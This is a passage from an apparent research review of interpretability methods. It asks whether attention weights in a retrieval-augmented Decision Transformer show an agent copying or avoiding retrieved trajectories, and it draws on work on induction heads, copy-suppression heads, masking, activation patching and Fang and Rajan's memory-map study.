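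Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating the higher standard as pass-or-fail. Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. For example, RA-DT's maps could be reliable when the record is a success and unreliable when it is a failure.

### The dispute in large transformers

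*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question of whether attention weights explain a model's choice as contested, and notes that the early studies mostly concerned classifiers rather than models that generate text. The standard of proof has changed, however. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when somebody intervenes on the model. It adds that training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights would fail this condition because their classifiers were not trained with such weights.

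Attention weights can predict the effect of removing part of the input fairly well if a researcher combines them properly. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the weights of different heads as separate pieces of evidence and learns from examples how to combine them to predict this effect. It does about as well as methods that need far more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. The model has 32 layers of 36 heads, so the method can use 1,152 average weights for each image region. The weights therefore contain information about what matters, but learning which heads are informative required measuring the effects of removals, and a plain attention map shows the weights without that step.

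*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. In the hardest cases, attention to the instruction barely differed between failures and successes. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. The paper therefore calls attention a "routing" signal, which shows where information goes but does not show what the model does with it.

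Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the field in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They sensibly regard attention maps as a useful source of hypotheses but want researchers to check each one causally, above all by switching off individual heads and measuring what changes.

### Which objections apply to RA-DT

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. RA-DT instead has several cross-attention layers, which are the only route from the record to the action. This does not guarantee that its attention maps explain the action, because the classifiers' predictions also depended on the text only through the attention layer's weighted sum, and the weights were still a poor guide. A researcher who knows that all information from the record passes through these layers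 may still misjudge which information passed through.

RA-DT's advantage is that it doesn't mix the retrieved tokens. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing caused their weak correlations, and Serrano and Smith's results also suggest this. In how it handles retrieved tokens, RA-DT therefore resembles the simple networks in which attention weights worked best as explanations, so much of the 2019 case against them doesn't apply here.

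Information can still mix between the tokens of the agent's current attempt. Suppose the agent is at step 5, and a head in the first layer reads the goal's coordinates from the retrieved record into the token for step 3. Self-attention in the second layer can then carry them from step 3 to step 5. The attention row for step 5 would show little weight on those coordinates, even though they determined the move. To rule out that the agent used a retrieved token, a reader has to check every row.

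The problem of alternative weights also remains, and it is easy to see in Dark-Room. In a complete record of an optimal attempt at (4,6), the agent is on the goal in 90 of the 100 recorded states. A head could move its weight from the last of these states to any of the other 89 and receive the same coordinates. If a researcher deleted the last state, the agent would probably still walk to the goal. High weight on that state is therefore consistent with the agent using the goal's location, but the agent may not need that particular token.

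Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights would be worth running here for the same reason. The agent needs its memory, but it may not need to attend to particular parts of a record. If all tokens had equal weight, the goal's coordinates would still make up nine tenths of what a head received from this record's state tokens, and the agent might do quite well.

An attention map can also show weight on retrieved tokens that the network ignores, and this problem is worse in RA-DT than in the text classifiers. A classifier has only the text to go on, whereas RA-DT also has its current attempt and a desired return, and could choose a move from these alone. Schmied and colleagues trained one network with trajectory pieces from random goals, which by their account it ignored. Its attention weights must still have summed to one in every row, and a researcher who drew its map would have found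 some tokens with more weight than others and could have invented an explanation for them.

Deliberate hiding is the smallest concern, because Schmied and colleagues trained RA-DT to predict actions and did not penalise attention to any part of the record. Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with paired sequences come closest to RA-DT's design, because there one sequence attends to another. In one experiment, a network reversed lists with 99.8 per cent accuracy while putting only 0.01 per cent of its attention weight on the matching items. But that network combined information across items before applying attention, and it reached 84.1 per cent with no attention at all, so it had other ways to get the information. A token with a low weight could still affect RA-DT's choice if its vector is long. RA-DT produces the vector for a return-to-go by multiplying the number by learned values, so a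 return of 90 may well yield a longer vector than a return of 0.

A map of this kind also can't show that the meaning of one token depends on another. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who explain a decision with a heat map assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. But in a Dark-Room record, the final position (4,6) is a place to go if the return-to-go beside it is positive, and a place to avoid if the return-to-go is zero. The map showed high weight on both tokens for the successful and the failed record alike.

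Finally, Kadem and Zheng report that studies which switch off heads have dealt almost entirely with self-attention, and they expect cross-attention to be harder to study because the effects overlap. In RA-DT, switching off a self-attention head would change the queries that later cross-attention layers use to read the record. The agent might then move differently either because it lost information about its own attempt or because it read the record differently.

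## The case for combining attention weights with interventions

The objections from 2019 still allow a more modest use of attention weights, as a description of one part of a mechanism. The weights show where a head reads, but what it writes depends on other matrices. Testing whether the agent's move depends on that output requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's input or internals.

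### Reading and writing

A head's query and key matrices determine where it reads. Its value matrix and its share of the output matrix determine what it writes. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and $x_j$ is the vector for token j, the head adds

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

to token i. An attention map shows only the $a_{ij}$. Two heads with the same queries and keys but different $W_V$ and $W_O$ would have identical maps for the same input and could have opposite effects. Suppose a cross-attention head in RA-DT puts 0.6 of its weight on a recorded move to the right. It may make a move to the right more likely, make it less likely (as heads that suppress copying do in language models), or write something that has no bearing on the move.

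In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph traced both halves in a Decision Transformer small enough to analyze part by part. The agent has to reach a green square in a grid, and walking into a wall or a moving obstacle gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The network has one layer with two attention heads, and its input is a desired return and the agent's current view. When the desired return is 0.9, the agent heads for the goal and avoids obstacles, but when it is −1, the agent avoids the goal and no longer avoids obstacles.

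One head is responsible for avoiding obstacles. While the square ahead is empty, the head attends to the desired return, and its output favors moving forward. When an obstacle is ahead, the head attends to the agent's view instead, and its output makes moving forward less likely. An attention map would show that the head attended to the view, but not whether this made the agent turn away or walk on. When Joseph switched the head off, the agent walked into obstacles even with a desired return of 0.9.

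Wall avoidance works differently, because the view's vector affects the output without passing through an attention head. By Joseph's rough calculation, the square ahead contributes −3.17 to moving forward if it is a wall, 0.14 if it is an obstacle and 1.42 if it is the goal. Attention maps cannot show this direct effect, and RA-DT's current state can bypass cross-attention in the same way. Joseph offers the analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and some details come from a clumsy encoding in which an obstacle is encoded as three quarters of a goal.

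*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in a language model as a channel with two gates. The first requires the query and key to match along a direction the head responds to. The second requires the token being read to contain something along a direction the head copies. A token that passes the first gate but fails the second has a high attention weight but little effect.

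### How an induction head copies

The best-known mechanism for copying from context is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by two properties: it attends to the token that followed an earlier match for the current one, and it makes that token more likely as the next output. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and each word is one token:

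1. In an earlier layer, another head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token. "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the new "Mrs" with this information and puts its weight on "Dursley".
3. It writes "Dursley" towards the output, which makes the word more likely to come next.

The key that attracts the weight in step 2 must contain information about the preceding token. The identity of "Dursley" affects what the head writes but has little effect on where it attends.

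Olsson and colleagues tested this with interventions. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only transformers, the models lost almost all of their in-context learning, measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. One-layer transformers don't normally form induction heads because they have no earlier layer for step 1. When the researchers changed the architecture to mix each token's key with the previous token's key, one-layer models did develop in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

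They also scored heads separately on finding the match and on copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a head that copies text word for word scored 0.75 on matching and 0.89 on copying. A head that helps translate between English, French and German scored 0.85 and 0.20. The translation head finds the match at least as reliably, but its output seems to need further processing before it becomes a word. An attention map would make the two heads look more alike than they are, because it shows only where each head attends.

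This kind of copying happens even when it makes the prediction worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does. A model became worse at predicting "Potter" there after it had formed induction heads.

### From repeated words to repeated states

For an agent, the match is an earlier visit to the same state, and the item after it is the action taken there. At cell (2,3), a head of this kind would find the earlier visit to (2,3) in the record and copy the move made there.

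*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) builds this lookup into an Algorithm Distillation agent. Each token combines a state with the action and reward that led to it. A fixed attention pattern searches the history for matching states, or for whole matching tokens, and reads the token after the match. That token contains the move made from the matching state, its reward and the cell it led to.

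With the built-in lookup, the researchers had to try just over 20 combinations of training settings to find the best model in a 9×9 Dark-Room with 60 training goals, compared with more than 400 without it. In a larger task with a hidden key and door, they estimate that the lookup reduced the training data needed by a factor of 27. The lookup is evidently useful to such agents, but these results don't show whether ordinary agents learn it for themselves.

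RA-DT can't do it in the usual way because Schmied and colleagues feed each retrieved token into cross-attention without a layer that could carry out step 1. The key for a recorded move to the right therefore contains no information about the cell the agent moved from. But Olsson and colleagues found signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which one head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies its position, and a later head reads the token after that copy. RA-DT uses positional embeddings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. If the retrieved tokens have them too, one cross-attention layer could find the recorded state (2,3) and the next could read the action beside it.

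This would fit the map of the successful record, which has high weights on a similar state and on the action taken there. It fits less well with RA-DT's variant that has only one cross-attention layer, which performed about as well even though it can't go back to the record for the action. That variant could instead find an action by timestep. On a direct route from (0,0), the two coordinates add up to the number of moves made, so the action at the same timestep comes from a cell equally far from the start. Or the agent could read the goal's coordinates from the end of the record and ignore the recorded actions.

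All three mechanisms would often produce the same moves after a successful attempt, and the published map doesn't rule any of them out. Changing only the recorded action at (2,3) would help distinguish them. An agent that looks up actions by state should then move differently at (2,3), while an agent that heads for the goal's coordinates should not.

### Ways to test what a weight does

Attention masking stops the network from reading chosen tokens, usually by setting their scores to minus infinity so that the softmax gives them a weight of zero. If the agent still makes the same move, it didn't need to read them at that point. In Dark-Room, a researcher could mask all 90 states at (4,6) in an optimal record and check whether the agent still finds the goal.

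Forced attention does the reverse by letting the network attend only to the chosen tokens. If the network still makes the right move, those tokens were sufficient.

Activation patching takes an internal vector from one run of the network and inserts it into another. Cho and colleagues saved the vector for "he" from a sequence such as "Newton, he", used it to replace the ordinary "he" vector in a set of questions, and measured how much the answers changed. With RA-DT, a researcher could save the cross-attention output from a run whose record ends at (4,6), insert it into a run whose record ends at (9,5), and see whether the agent heads for (4,6).

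Integrated gradients compare the real input with a baseline from which some information is missing. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part of the input along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\beta$$

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and F is the score of the action under study. The factor in front makes the value zero for any part of the input that is identical in x and x′.

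Researchers can also switch off whole heads to test their importance, which often doesn't match their attention weights. Kadem and Zheng report that, in one study of language models, heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads with lower average weights were essential for rare words. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that manipulating heads specialised in scores changes how closely a language model's output probabilities follow the scores in its context.

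Schmied and colleagues' analysis of attention maps includes no test of this kind.

### Learning which heads to trust

Interventions are expensive if a researcher has to repeat them for every decision. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use a limited number of them to learn how far to trust each head. They define the influence of a piece of text by what happens when it is missing: the more its removal lowers the probability of the model's answer, the greater its influence. They then estimate the influence of a piece s as

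$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head.

To find the coefficients, they ran each of 2,000 examples 32 times, masking each piece of the input with a probability of one half and recording how likely the original answer still was. They chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining pieces followed the answer's probability as closely as possible. These 64,000 runs are needed only once. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run of the model.

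In one example, a model had to find the length of a player's shortest field goal in an American football report. The weights of one head fell on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the player's three field goals, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging the weights of all heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary word, but the learned combination picked out relevant words. The learned combination worked well even on a model for which plain averages did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of questions worked about as well as those learned for the particular task.

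If RA-DT's cross-attention layers have eight heads each, this method would need only 32 coefficients. But the sum is accurate only if the effects of removing different pieces add up, and in an optimal record they don't. The goal's coordinates appear in 90 state tokens. If a researcher masks each token with a probability of one half, about 45 of them remain, so the agent still has the coordinates and none of the 90 would appear to matter much. The researcher would have to mask all 90 together as a single piece.

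The choice of training examples also matters. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* describes an estimator trained only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so that it captures attention patterns that go with successful reasoning. An estimator for RA-DT trained only on successful episodes could misjudge failed ones, where any avoidance would have to appear.

### A transformer that stores results in its memory

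Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, combined several of these methods to find out how an in-context agent uses its memory. They trained a three-layer transformer as Lee and colleagues did, to predict the best action from a set of recorded interactions. Each memory token contains one step from a mostly random walk through the environment: a state, the action taken, the next state and the reward. The last token in the input, the query token, contains the agent's current state.

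They used two kinds of environment, a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal and a branching maze with a reward at the end of one branch. From each junction in the maze, the agent can move to the left child, the right child or the parent, or stay where it is. The test maze has seven levels and 127 places. In both environments, the network receives each place as a list of ten numbers that is new in every task, so it has to work out from its memory which places are adjacent.

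In the grid, the agent usually reached the reward almost as quickly as possible after encountering it only once. When its memory contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the agent took the shortest route in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random choices. It often crossed cells that weren't in its memory, so it clearly wasn't replaying the recorded route.

Fang and Rajan first considered whether the agent was planning a path, which at the moment of decision would require it to read about the places between itself and the goal. They used integrated gradients with a baseline that set all recorded actions to zero. Steps near the agent and near the goal had a strong influence, and those in between had little. But under the standard formula, this baseline can give credit only to the recorded actions, so the result doesn't rule out that the agent used the intermediate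 states.

The masking experiments address that possibility. Fang and Rajan blocked the query token from attending to any memory token that involved a given place, one place at a time, and repeated this in each layer. Masking the intermediate places on the path left the agent's decisions correct in both environments.

In the grid, masking tokens near the agent or the goal did make the agent's decisions worse, but only in layer 2. To find out what that layer does, the researchers trained linear decoders, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a token's vector. By layer 2, the decoders could recover the agent's position with an error of less than one cell, and the direction from the agent to the goal with high accuracy. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network arranges the places into a map, works out the angle to the goal and picks an action in that direction.

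The tree maze needs a different method. The best action is to return to the parent at every junction except the six on the way from the root to the reward, where the agent has to go left or right. Using forced attention, Fang and Rajan found that the query token in the last layer needed to attend only to memory tokens that involved the agent's current state. Most of those tokens record steps that earned no reward, so it isn't obvious how the agent could use them to decide which way to go.

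The memory tokens that entered the last layer contained more than the recorded steps. From these tokens, a decoder could tell whether a step lay on the route between the root and the reward. In earlier layers, the decoder was most accurate for steps very close to the reward or very far from it, and in later layers it became accurate for the steps in between. This suggests that the memory tokens exchange information until the whole route is marked.

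A second round of forced attention supports this account. The agent still chose correctly when it could read only tokens for its current state that lay on the marked route, but its decisions got worse when it could read only those that lay off the route. This is better evidence than the decoders alone provide, because a decoder can find information that the network never uses.

So the weight on a token may not reflect the raw event recorded there. At a junction five moves above the reward, the last layer's map would show weight on an uneventful step nearby. A reader might conclude that the agent had ignored the reward, even though the reward was what had made that token useful.

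The recorded direction of the step didn't matter either, as tokens for steps away from the reward worked as well as tokens for steps towards it. Suppose the random walk went from the left child back up to the agent's current junction. The recorded action is "go to the parent", but the researchers could also decode the reverse action, "go to the left child", and the agent may well use that information to choose its move. An observer who saw high attention weight on a recorded move and an agent doing the opposite could easily conclude that the agent was avoiding that move.

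The masking results show only that the query token doesn't need to attend to the intermediate places. The other memory tokens may already have attended to those places when the model marked the route. If Fang and Rajan had deleted those steps from the memory, the agent might have failed to find its way.

Stored results can't explain everything the agent does in the grid. A memory token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a step recorded before the first reward contains no information about where the goal is. Yet the agent did just as well from cells it had seen only before the first reward.

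Fang and Rajan analysed only the best of several trained networks for each environment, so the others might have learned different solutions. However, a six-layer network also showed influence concentrated near the agent and the goal in tree mazes.

### What this means for RA-DT

RA-DT can't store results in a retrieved record this way, because Schmied and colleagues left out the encoder that would have let the retrieved tokens exchange information. The key for a recorded state (2,3) therefore contains no information about whether the attempt later reached the goal.

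The return-to-go is an exception that the designers built in. It is also a stored result, but a program computed it and its meaning is known. On a direct route to (4,6), it is already 90 at step 3, before any reward has arrived, so high attention weight on it doesn't mean that anything important happened at that step.

RA-DT can also store results in the tokens of its current attempt, and self-attention can pass them to later steps. A researcher could test for this by first masking the retrieved record only for the agent's current step. If the move stays the same, the researcher could then mask the record for the earlier steps as well. If the move now changes, that would suggest the agent was relying on information that earlier tokens had read from the record.

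Agents that read their whole history through self-attention are closer to Fang and Rajan's network. In ReLIC, a head's attention weight moved to moments when the robot had seen the requested object. By then, the tokens for those moments may have contained information from other parts of the history, so the attention map alone doesn't show that the agent used the sighting itself.

### Where interventions can mislead

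Masking a token also changes the weights of all the others, because the weights must still sum to one. For example, if a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the last state of a record, 0.25 to the last return-to-go and 0.15 to everything else, masking the last state raises the return-to-go's weight to 0.625 and the rest to 0.375. The agent may then move differently because it has lost the goal's coordinates, which were in the masked state, or because the head now gives the remaining tokens two and a half times as much weight.

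More generally, an intervention can put the network into a condition it never encountered in training, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Setting a head's output to zero carries this risk. Kadem and Zheng describe a milder alternative, replacing the output with its average over many inputs. Joseph used averages and got similar results with zeros, so the results are less likely to be an artifact of the removal method. In Dark-Room, changing one recorded action makes the record inconsistent, because the next state no longer follows from the action. Swapping in another real record avoids this but changes everything at once. Changing only the recorded reward is a narrower test.

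Removing a part can also understate its importance. If two heads do the same job, the agent can work with only one of them, so a researcher who removes each separately will conclude that neither matters. Later parts of the network may compensate for a missing head. Olsson and colleagues add that many transformers rescale their vectors before the output, which can hide the loss of one of two similar heads.

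An unchanged move is therefore weak evidence unless the same test produces a change elsewhere. Fang and Rajan's grid results meet this condition, because masking in layer 2 harmed the agent's decisions when the mask covered places near the agent or the goal. For RA-DT, a researcher could also switch off heads in pairs. Its 32 cross-attention heads form 496 pairs, and testing them all for a single move would be quick because the network has only 16 million parameters.

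## Whether attention to a trajectory signals copying or avoidance

Schmied and colleagues' two attention maps have high weights on similar tokens, but the agent imitated the successful trajectory and took a different route from the failed one. A reader therefore can't predict from the weights alone which behaviour will follow, because it also depends on what the network does with the tokens it attends to.

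### One weight, opposite effects

Suppose the agent stands at (2,3) and, before it reads a record, its five actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.20. A cross-attention head then puts a weight of 0.6 on a recorded move to the right. If c is the amount the head adds to the score of "right" per unit of weight, the probability of moving right becomes

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{0.6c}}{e^{0.6c}+4}$$

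where the 4 represents the other four actions, whose scores stay at zero. If c is 3, the score rises by 1.8 and the probability becomes about 0.60. If c is −3, the score falls by 1.8 and the probability becomes about 0.04. The attention map is identical in both cases, and it would also be identical if c were 0 and the head had no effect on the move.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compares what a language model's attention head adds in a particular text with what it adds on average. It attributes the difference to two sources, since the head can attend to unusual tokens and the surrounding text can change the value vectors of the tokens it reads.

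In RA-DT, the retrieved tokens don't exchange information, so a token's value vector doesn't depend on the rest of its record. A recorded move to the right has the same value vector in a failed record as in a successful one, apart from anything that marks its place in the sequence. For a given head, c should therefore have the same sign in both. If RA-DT copies good records and avoids bad ones, either its heads attend differently to the two or later layers use the heads' output differently.

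For example, a copying head might have a c of 3 and a suppressing head a c of −3. With a successful record, the copying head gives the recorded move a weight of 0.6 and the suppressing head gives it 0.1, so the probability of moving right is 0.53. With a failed record, the two heads swap weights and the probability is 0.05. A researcher who knew the sign of each head's c could predict the move from the separate maps, but the average weight across the two maps would be 0.35 for both records.

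### Copy suppression in language models

Some attention heads lower the score of the word they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses one of these, head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

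When the head's matrices were examined in isolation, attending to a single token made that token's score one of the ten that fell most for 84.7 per cent of the model's vocabulary. A second test used a query representing the prediction of one token, to see what attracts the head's attention. The best match was the same token for 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary. This test is idealised, since real queries contain more than a single prediction. But on ordinary web text, when the head gave a token a large weight, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2 per cent of the time.

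McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except suppress tokens that the model is about to repeat. This suppression accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the output probabilities. High attention from this head therefore usually means that another part of the network is copying a token and the head is suppressing it.

The suppression doesn't always prevent the copying. One test sentence mentions John and Mary going shopping and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". Three heads copy "John" to the output. Head 10.7 and a similar head lower its score, but "John" remains the top prediction. GPT-2 also contains backup heads that do the opposite. They attend less to a name that other heads are already copying, and they raise its score when they do attend to it. So more attention to "John" can make the word more or less likely, depending on the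 head.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found suppressing heads in Pythia, another family of language models, and traced them through training. Their test sentences have the same form, so the correct answer is the name that appears once. In each fully trained model, they replaced each head's output with an average and selected the head whose replacement most reduced the correct name's lead over the repeated one.

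| Model size (parameters) | Weight on the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's score | Fall in the correct name's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| 410 million | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| 1 billion | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

The attention weight of the head in the smallest model is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. Early in training, when the model chose the correct name 31.7 per cent of the time, the head gave the repeated name less than 0.01 of its weight. A thousand steps later, the weight was 0.849 and the direct effect on the name's score was −1.34. By the end of training, the weight had risen by only a tenth, to 0.934, while the effect had grown more than fourfold.

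At the early stage, other heads were copying the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin showed this by replacing the value vectors those heads read at the name's first mention with vectors for a different name, which moved the heads' contribution towards the new name. The same test would work on RA-DT, where one could replace the value vector of a recorded "right" with that of "left" and see which action the head then supports.

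A head can suppress tokens even if no earlier layer has copied them. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small networks in which two heads attend to the same tokens in parallel, one copying them and the other suppressing them. The suppressing head only slightly adjusts the output of the copying head, which dominates.

### Suppressing a copy is different from avoiding a mistake

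Even a head that reliably suppresses copying may not distinguish good content from bad. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that state a falsehood, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian", and then start the same sentence again. GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 such prompts. When the researchers multiplied two suppressing heads' attention to the false answer by ten, the number rose to 5,274. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers mostly left the model repeating the falsehood.

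The two heads suppress repetition whether the repeated statement is true or false, so they are not detecting falsehoods. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statements with true ones, strengthening the heads made the model perform worse, and at a factor of ten it gave the correct answer less than 70 per cent of the time.

Suppressing a wrong answer also doesn't supply the right one. In GPT-2, much of the improvement came from prompts whose subject already contained the true answer. On the other prompts, at a factor of ten, the model gave the true answer in 23 per cent of cases and neither the true nor the false answer in 45 per cent. Similarly, in the worked example of an agent, suppressing "right" raises the probability of each of the other four actions to 0.24 but doesn't show which of them leads to the goal.

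RA-DT could have learned such a head without learning anything about failure. McDougall and colleagues don't know why suppressing heads form, but one of their theories is that these heads correct overconfident copying. Schmied and colleagues removed near-duplicate records because they were also worried about excessive copying during training. A head that counteracts this copying would make the agent depart from successful records as well as failed ones.

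### How RA-DT might depart from a failed route

Suppose a failed record contains a move right at (2,3), and the agent moves up instead. At least three explanations are possible, and they predict different things about the attention map and the head's output.

A head that attends to a recorded move may be suppressing it. Its map would show weight on the recorded "right", but its output would lower that action's score, so switching the head off would make the agent more likely to move right. This would count as avoidance only if the head also attended more to the recorded move when the record is a failure. That could happen in RA-DT if an earlier cross-attention layer attended to the return-to-go and changed the later head's query.

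The published maps give this explanation little support. A suppressing head would need to attend to the action in the failed record. Schmied and colleagues mention no high attention weight on an action there, though their figure could have left out a head with a moderate weight.

The heads may instead merely pass on the recorded action and the return-to-go, leaving a later layer to combine them. Adding the two contributions wouldn't be enough. To change the effect on "right" from +1.8 to −1.8 when the return-to-go drops from 90 to 0, the return-to-go's contribution would have to fall by 3.6. With the same weights, it would fall by 3.6 for every failed record, so even a record that moved left at (2,3) would push the agent away from moving right.

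The feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector after attention, can make the effect of one token depend on another. Schmied and colleagues note that these layers hold most of the network's parameters. If the dependence arises there, the attention map would show weight on the action and the return-to-go for both good and bad records. The head's direct effect on "right" could also be the same for both, with the difference appearing only after the later feed-forward layer. Masking the return-to-go should remove that difference.

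This explanation fits the published maps better, because the return-to-go at the end of the record receives high weight in both. The later layer might instead combine that return-to-go with the last recorded state rather than an action. The agent would then head towards or away from a place, without judging individual moves.

Finally, the agent may be following a default policy that doesn't involve copying the record. Its attention heads would still have to put their weight somewhere, so the map could look much the same, but their output would hardly affect the move. If we masked the whole record, the agent would still move up.

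Fang and Rajan found that their tree-maze agent has a strong default tendency to return to the parent junction. They propose that it does so unless a memory token marks its current place as on the route between the root and the reward. Suppose the agent is at a junction off that route, and its memory contains an unrewarded step from there to the left child. It attends to tokens for its current place, finds none that mark the route, and returns to the parent. It would probably have done the same without that memory, though an observer might think it had learned to avoid the left branch.

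### Why avoidance needs a baseline

An agent that moves at random departs from any record 80 per cent of the time, so a single departure from a failed record is very weak evidence of avoidance. Even 14 departures in a row would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

Counting departures isn't the best method anyway, because the network outputs a probability for every action. A researcher can keep the agent at (2,3), leave its current attempt unchanged and record the probability of moving right in four conditions:

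- The agent has no record to read.
- It reads an unrelated record, such as a failed attempt that stayed in another part of the room.
- It reads the failed record that moved right at (2,3).
- It reads the same record, marked as successful.

The table shows invented probabilities of moving right for four kinds of agent.

| What the agent reads | Suppresses every recorded move | Avoids failed routes | Copies successes, otherwise uses its default | Ignores records |
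|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated record | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failed record | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Same record, marked successful | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

All four agents depart from the failed record at least 95 per cent of the time. Marking the record as successful separates the agents that respond to its outcome from those that don't, but it can't separate avoidance from failing to copy, because an agent that copies successes and otherwise follows its default also gives 0.60. Only the comparison with no record shows whether the failure itself made the move less likely.

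The unrelated record controls for the effect of having any record at all. Cross-attention adds something to the agent's vectors whenever there are tokens to read, which could change the move even if the content is irrelevant. If the probability of moving right fell equally with both failed records, the recorded move at (2,3) couldn't be the reason.

To mark a failed record as successful, a researcher has to change both its rewards and its returns-to-go. For example, if the agent walked straight to (9,5) in 14 moves and stayed there, the researcher could change the last 86 rewards from 0 to 1 and recalculate the returns. The edited record would be internally consistent because it matches what the agent would have stored if the goal had been at (9,5).

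A researcher should also repeat the test in several cells, because even an agent that learns from failure has no reason to reject every move in a failed record. Moving from (2,3) to (3,3) brings the agent closer to 70 of the room's 100 cells. A failed record that passed through (3,3) rules out only the cells it visited, so the agent might sensibly repeat the move and leave the recorded path later. A test at (2,3) alone would then miss the avoidance, which would appear in the places the agent goes.

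Instructions can also cause departures. In one version of the method in *Reward Is Enough*, a language model is instructed on every other attempt to give a response that differs from all its earlier ones. On those attempts, the model has a reason to depart from its earlier responses whether those responses scored well or badly.

### Which of these measurements exist

Schmied and colleagues already have a condition without a retrieved record, because RA-DT's memory is empty throughout its first episode. They report the reward from these first episodes but not the action probabilities, which the comparison requires. The plain Decision Transformer also acts without retrieved records, but it can't replace this baseline because it is a separately trained network and may act differently by default.

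One RA-DT variant was trained with unrelated records but evaluated with normal retrieval, so its results don't show how the standard RA-DT would act if it received an unrelated record.

Schmied and colleagues also varied how much an episode's return affects which record the agent receives. Performance declined when the return had no influence. Any agent that copies successes would do worse if it received fewer of them, so this result is little evidence of what the agent does with failures. They don't report a test in which the agent reads the same record with a different outcome.

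Fang and Rajan's masking experiments come closer, because they changed what a trained agent could read and measured the effect on its decisions. But they measured whether the decisions got worse, not whether the agent became more or less likely to repeat a particular recorded action. Fang and Rajan also removed the rewards from the agent's memory, but then examined how the network represented places instead of which moves the agent made. In the grid, that representation hardly changed.

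Joseph measured the direction of a head's effect on an agent's actions, but did so in a small Decision Transformer with no retrieved trajectory. Neither Schmied and colleagues nor Fang and Rajan report whether a head that attends to a recorded action raises or lowers that action's score.

For RA-DT, a researcher could easily answer part of this question by passing each of the five recorded actions through a cross-attention head's value and output matrices and calculating the direct effect on each of the five action scores. This gives 800 numbers for the 32 heads and doesn't require running the agent. The calculation would miss effects that pass through later layers, so it would be least informative for the variant with a single cross-attention layer at the bottom. Head 10.7 was easier to analyse because it is in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small and most of its effect on the model's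 performance is direct.

For language-model agents, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) does make the comparison with and without a failed attempt. It measures how likely small models are to make a particular tool call before and after they see that call fail. It compares the failed call with a fixed set of alternatives that includes the correct one, so a rise in all their probabilities cancels out. After the models saw the failure, the failed call became much more likely and was often their top choice, which it had never been before. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) likewise finds that errors in stored attempts spread to similar tasks when an agent retrieves those attempts.

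## Whether recorded rewards decide what is copied

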